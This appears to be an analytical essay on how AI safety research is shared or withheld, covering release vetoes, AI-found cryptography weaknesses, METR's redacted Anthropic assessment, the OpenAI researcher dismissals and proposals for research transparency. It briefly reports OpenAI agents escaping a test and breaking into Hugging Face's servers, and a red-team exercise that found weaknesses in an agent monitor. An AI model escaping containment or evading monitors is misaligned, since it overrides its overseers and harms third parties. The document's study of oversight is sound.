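The rules for release can block harmless results, because every member of a project has a veto. If each of ten members independently has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless result, at least one will block it about 40% of the time. Conjecture accepted this bias toward caution because it thought a leak could be catastrophic. It planned to review the policy every quarter. Its undated *Information Hazard Policy* page lists the same three levels.

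EleutherAI relied on its members' judgement. It never had a rule of releasing everything, and it considered possible harms before releasing a major model. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that a group working in public can't examine all its discussions in the same way. It depends on community norms to get people to share information responsibly.

Norms may work well among people who know one another and expect to meet again, but a public server also has newcomers who haven't learned the norms. The person who fails to see a danger is also the one most likely to post the result. EleutherAI's later paper *Deep Ignorance* tested how to build public models with less knowledge of dangerous biology. This reduces the harm a released model can do, but it doesn't address dangerous ideas posted in the chat.

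### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In late 2026, AI companies faced a much more urgent decision about disclosing weaknesses their researchers had found in widely used cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that an AI model had helped researchers find attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running it on a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was harder to check, even with a proof in Lean.

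Green also thought the timing was good (quoted in Willison, 2026). The world is moving to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers, so new attacks can expose weak candidates before everyone depends on them.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that already protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. According to the statement, the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards.

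Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the statement followed a week of conflicting warnings that had rattled markets. Partial disclosure can cause alarm because people know that something is wrong but can't tell how serious it is.

The companies had good reasons to withhold the methods, judging by Shevlane and Dafoe's questions. A defence exists, but replacing cryptography is much slower than installing a patch. Anthropic and OpenAI had brought forward the work of moving their own systems from several years out, and still expected to finish only in the first half of 2027. Attackers who had the methods now could use them before most organisations were ready.

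However, secrecy probably helps only for a limited time. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others may too. The announcement also revealed to rivals that there was something to find, which Bostrom calls an idea hazard, but it would have been hard to persuade defenders to hurry without revealing this. Independent cryptographers can't check the companies' assurance that the danger isn't immediate.

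The day before the statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had called responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use, particularly if people need time to prepare (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But she argued against slowing legitimate research. She thought this would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open attempts to break it. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. The article discloses that she also co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

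The companies cited her argument in defence of continuing their tests. The argument is strong if adversaries are close behind, since defenders then need as much warning as they can get, but weaker if the companies are far ahead. Bostrom describes how a country with a large military lead can harm itself by hurrying to invent new weapons, because its discoveries eventually leak. Similarly, a company that finds a weakness years before anyone else would have creates a secret that somebody could steal. Outsiders can't easily tell how far ahead the companies are, and the companies are keeping their discovery dates private.

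Goldwasser's article also shows that one field can treat its results differently depending on how dangerous they are. On 30 November Anthropic had published other findings about the lattice problems behind some post-quantum encryption. She judged that using the attack against today's systems would take astronomical quantum computing resources. Researchers could therefore study and criticise that work in public, while only a small group had access to the findings about cryptography already in use.

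### Tiers of access inside an open project

An open project could keep most of its work public and restrict only the dangerous parts. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that researchers can release a general insight, detailed results, code, data, a trained model or an easy-to-use tool, and each helps different people. Code matters most to people who couldn't write it themselves, and a trained model matters most to those who couldn't afford to train it. AI companies already restrict some abilities this way. OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly in 2026 but limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

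A volunteer project could use a simple process in which contributors send any result they are unsure about to a private address before posting it. A few named reviewers, including some from outside the project, would decide by majority vote within two weeks whether to publish it. If they withheld a result, they would set a date to reconsider it. The vote prevents one person from releasing or blocking a result alone, and the date keeps a decision to withhold from becoming permanent by default.

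There should be few reviewers, because if each person has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, a group of five will keep it 77% of the time and a group of thirty only 21% of the time. Their decisions also need some outside check. Bostrom warns that secrecy has often served insiders, who gain status and power from access to secrets. A reviewer might sincerely overestimate the danger of a result that would embarrass the project or help a rival.

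Deciding whom to admit to the restricted part is harder. An open project can accept strangers because it can judge their work without knowing who they are, but it can't check in the same way whether a stranger will keep a secret. The organisers might admit people with a long record of public contributions, which would give newcomers a way in, but the restricted part would no longer be an open collaboration.

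A private address also doesn't help when people see no danger in what they are posting. Moderators could read everything before it appears, but that would badly slow a fast discussion. Deleting a post afterwards may not help if readers have already copied it, and may draw attention to it.

Restricted tiers are therefore most practical when people know in advance which part is dangerous. For a test of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, the organisers could publish the software and the overall scores but keep the questions and answers private. Volunteers could still improve the software using harmless sample questions. A conceptual discussion is much harder to divide this way, because the dangerous part may be an idea nobody expected, and a reader may be the first to recognise the danger.

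## Results that companies keep confidential

AI companies also withhold findings because rivals could profit from them, even when publication would endanger nobody. These companies have the most capable models and employ many alignment researchers, so contributors to an open project can't see some of the evidence they most need.

### What outside researchers lack

The most obvious thing companies withhold is model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Without them, outsiders can send a model questions but can't study its internals or retrain it themselves. Other groups therefore had to repeat Anthropic's circuit tracing on smaller, open models.

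Outsiders also know little about training methods. A model may do well on a safety test because it is safe, or because its training included something very like the test. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell which explanation is right from the scores companies publish. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but she was giving her own views.

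Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them. Someone who tests only public models is therefore studying an earlier stage of the technology.

Companies usually keep incident records internal too. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Outsiders could not have worked out from public information what the agents had been trying to do.

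Negative results are the least visible gap in what companies publish. A company has little reason to publish a method that failed, so its rivals may spend months trying the same method. In a Polymath discussion, anyone can read the abandoned ideas.

Even a published result may lack the details needed to judge it. Anthropic appeared to claim that its model Mythos had made employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complained that there was virtually no public information about the survey behind this figure or what Anthropic meant by it.

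### How companies keep results private

Employees of AI companies normally sign confidentiality agreements, which also cover safety findings. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it as well, but stopped in 2024 after the news site Vox reported the practice. Since January 2026, a California law has protected certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or to managers, but it doesn't give them a right to post the evidence on a forum.

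Companies also review papers before researchers can publish them. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made its review stricter and introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in 2024 that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. These are accounts from staff and former staff, and outsiders can't count the papers that reviewers stopped.

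Trade secret law protects valuable information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so companies have a reason to restrict access even when they trust the person asking. Companies also sue each other over trade secrets. In September 2025, for example, Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI in a lawsuit of hiring xAI's staff to obtain its trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. The California law lets companies remove trade secrets from the safety documents it requires them to publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

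Competition law limits what rivals may agree to. A joint promise to delay a product could count as an illegal agreement even if made for safety reasons. In December 2024 the US competition authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies with less advice. No authority is known to have acted against AI companies for sharing safety research, so the law may deter companies mainly by making their lawyers cautious. Cotra says sharing detailed information privately with competitors is very hard, both socially and legally.

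### What METR saw at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included around fifteen interviews. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

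Anthropic also provided internal data that outsiders almost never see. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of this data, which includes measurements from training, the computing power used for each kind of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

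Part of the evidence was a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, though other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

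METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have worked at 1.2 times its old rate without AI, instead of twice that rate.

Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could tell readers when this happened and whether its findings depended on the missing information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

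| Conclusion | What a reader can examine | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are rising about 1.9 times as fast | METR's method and the range of other estimates | Anthropic's scores for unreleased models |
| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast overall | The benchmark evidence and METR's reasoning | METR's judgement of the missing evidence |
| AI explains most of the acceleration | The public arguments for and against | METR's judgement, and what staff told it |
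| No bottleneck is likely to stop further acceleration soon | Very little | An analysis that Anthropic removed |

METR also had to take some things on trust. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR could check whether Anthropic's figures were consistent with each other, but it didn't measure those models' scores itself.

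Its access still revealed something that readers of Anthropic's public reports could not have known. In August the company had written publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a best estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an investor filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models.

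Removing this much important evidence was unusual for METR. On LessWrong, Sato listed what METR had left out of its 2025 report on GPT-5, such as some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, likewise said that it left out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

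Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't tell from the redactions which reason mattered more, because someone worried about a race between AI companies might withhold the same details as someone who only wanted to protect Anthropic's lead.

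### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), the Journal's sources alleged that the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

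OpenAI told reporters that its investigation had confirmed that three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The company did not say publicly what the information was or who had received it.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account a week later in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Each had been doing different work, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. They wrote that OpenAI was still working out its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood.

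Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed, believed senior people supported the work, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

In the letter's account of Wang's case, OpenAI had given her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but they did not. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

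All three denied being the source of an article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They wrote that the article had undermined their work.

OpenAI disputed their version on 9 October, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

| Point in dispute | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why it dismissed them | Balesni believes they put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests | A breach of trust, unconnected with safety concerns or speaking out |
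| Whether the rules were clear | Policies were still developing, and they followed the norms of the time | They violated clear policies |
| Korbak's contact with METR | He was told that the way he communicated with METR was the reason, but got no details | No specific public explanation |

Outsiders can't judge from the public statements whether sharing the information was harmful or dismissal was proportionate, because they don't know what the information was. An employee can also break a rule in good faith, and the company may not have explained the rule well.

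The effect on other employees may not depend on who is right. The letter's most practical request was for OpenAI to explain how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Until it does, a cautious researcher may decide not to answer an evaluator's question. In 2024, OpenAI had also dismissed two safety researchers over alleged leaks, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

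Some work with outsiders was still published after the dismissals. On 22 October METR released the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new ones. The exercise may have taken place before the dismissals, so it doesn't show whether cooperation has become harder.

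### A paper that crossed company lines

A year earlier, the same three people had helped researchers at rival companies agree in public. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) had 41 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Others came from METR, universities, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems.

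Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a person or a program can check it for signs of misbehaviour. The paper argued that this opportunity is fragile, because some kinds of training could make the written reasoning misleading or remove it. It asked developers to measure how well they can monitor a model's reasoning, and to consider this when they choose how to train and deploy the model.

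Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter that they had started the paper before joining OpenAI, and that two of them were its lead authors. Starting it outside the leading companies may have helped, since none of the companies had to invite its competitors. Researchers could also support the paper's general recommendation without revealing their company's secrets, such as how it trained its models.

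Confidentiality seems to have made Balesni's later work at OpenAI harder. A company that promises not to build systems it can't monitor may have to reveal something about the designs it is considering, which rivals would like to know.

The paper is good evidence that researchers can collaborate across companies, but it was not written as an open collaboration. There appears to have been no public call for contributors, and readers saw only the finished text, so outsiders could raise objections only after the authors had agreed on their recommendations.

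### The case for public evidence

Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible, so that readers can form their own views. She argues that nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of AI systems, and that companies' claims about it are too vague to verify. Auditors would therefore have no settled standard to apply. She thinks the field first needs more evidence about what companies do and how well it works.

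She expects three benefits from publishing it. Companies could copy one another's safety methods and test them on their own systems, which current reports are rarely detailed enough to allow. Scientists outside the industry, who stand to gain much less from fast progress than company employees do, could join the discussion. Readers could see whether an evaluator had done a good job, which would make it harder for companies to choose friendly evaluators.

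METR came close to this standard in its Hugging Face investigation. Cotra admits that METR did not publish its prompts or code, but she thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. After the Anthropic assessment, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than it would like. METR ran both investigations, so the difference probably came from the subject. Evidence about what some agents did in July is less useful to a competitor than evidence about how to do AI research faster.

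The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed going much further in its *Plan A* of July 2026. The United States and China would regulate advanced AI together and make nearly all AI research visible. As Cotra (2026) summarises the rule in *Total research transparency would be nice*, anyone could see roughly what any AI researcher can see, including training code and designs, and could run the same experiments. Customer data would remain protected, and model weights would be protected even from the researchers.

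Cotra supports the idea partly because of her experience with METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. METR had to prepare its questions in advance and show that each was obviously connected to the risk it was studying. It could ask whether models reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four companies said their models did not. It couldn't ask the companies to describe their training in detail, although the answer might have revealed a problem that nobody had thought of.

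Lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the companies' answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. When the group could talk to more people, those people raised a range of considerations that the group had missed, but METR had already collected its answers. This is some evidence for early openness.

*Plan A* would also make rules easier to enforce, since outsiders and rival companies could see what a developer was doing. They could check whether anyone had trained a system to be secretly loyal to its maker. Of all the proposals, this is the closest to open collaboration, because people outside the company could see unfinished work and try to improve it.

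### Objections and replies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives security as one reason for not publishing everything relevant to safety, since attackers would read the research too. Protecting the weights stops people from copying a finished model, but a government or large company with enough computers could still use published training code to make its own.

Sharing with a few outsiders also carries some risk. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public models, and that in May they had tried to reach its internal data through a connection left open by mistake. It believes they got no sensitive information, but it described both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. An evaluator that holds secrets from several companies is an attractive target. Publishing evidence that isn't dangerous would leave it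 with less to protect.

Companies also object that they paid for their research and that it would lose its value if competitors could read it. Cotra concedes that *Plan A* would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property. A rule that applied to every company would at least let each one read its rivals' work, although the leading company would give up more than it received. Publication also avoids one legal difficulty, since a company can usually publish its own safety methods without an agreement with a competitor.

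The hardest objection to publishing is that helping rivals catch up can also reduce safety. Suppose a leading company plans to use its six-month lead to make a system safer. If it publishes a training method that lets a rival catch up by four months, it has only two months left for this work. *Plan A* proposes limiting everyone's pace at the same time, but this requires an agreement between the United States and China that both can enforce. Without one, a company that published everything might make the race worse.

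This is a much weaker reason for withholding most evidence about safety itself. A company can report how often its monitoring missed a dangerous action without explaining how to train a better model. It could often publish a failed safety method too. Evidence about the speed of research is harder to separate, as the Anthropic case shows. A company could summarize that evidence or delay publishing it for a year, although a year-old estimate may be of little use when models improve this quickly.

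### Access without full publication

Between secrecy and full publication there are several arrangements, which differ in who can contribute and who can check the result.

| Arrangement | Who can contribute | Who can check the results |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing among companies | Their employees | Participating companies, and others only if they publish |
| Embedded evaluators | People from organisations the company admits | The evaluators, and readers as far as redactions allow |
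| Research access to a model | Customers or approved researchers | Others with the same access, while the company still offers the model |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Anyone with enough computing power |
| Total research transparency | Anyone | Anyone |

The public learns the least from what companies share with each other. In March 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes the main American developers, agreed to exchange information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities. Outsiders can't tell how much they have exchanged since then. But that summer OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results.

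Research access lets many more people take part. Outsiders can find failures by prompting a model, and others can try the same prompts. But they usually can't see how the company trained it, and may be unable to repeat an experiment once the company withdraws the model. With downloadable weights they can repeat experiments for years, though few companies release their strongest models this way.

Embedded evaluators see the most, but there are very few of them. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic began giving METR this access the following month and is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

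Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, its access depends on Anthropic's permission, and some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Embedded evaluators also differ from bank supervisors, to whom Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared them, because a bank can't send its supervisors away when it dislikes their findings.

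In May, METR (2026) publicly criticised an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research, judging that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. This answers the worry that METR would say only what Anthropic wanted, but the objection about power remains because Anthropic can still end the arrangement or remove the evidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should use its legal powers to obtain the full November assessment, which other readers can't see.

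An open project could also work through embedded evaluators. Contributors could write a test in public, try it on models that anyone can download, and then ask an evaluator to run it on a company's internal models. Anyone could contribute without seeing confidential information, and anyone could check the test, though not the company's results. The company would have to agree to this. An evaluator with two or three people on site could run only a few tests, so the project would need to choose them carefully.
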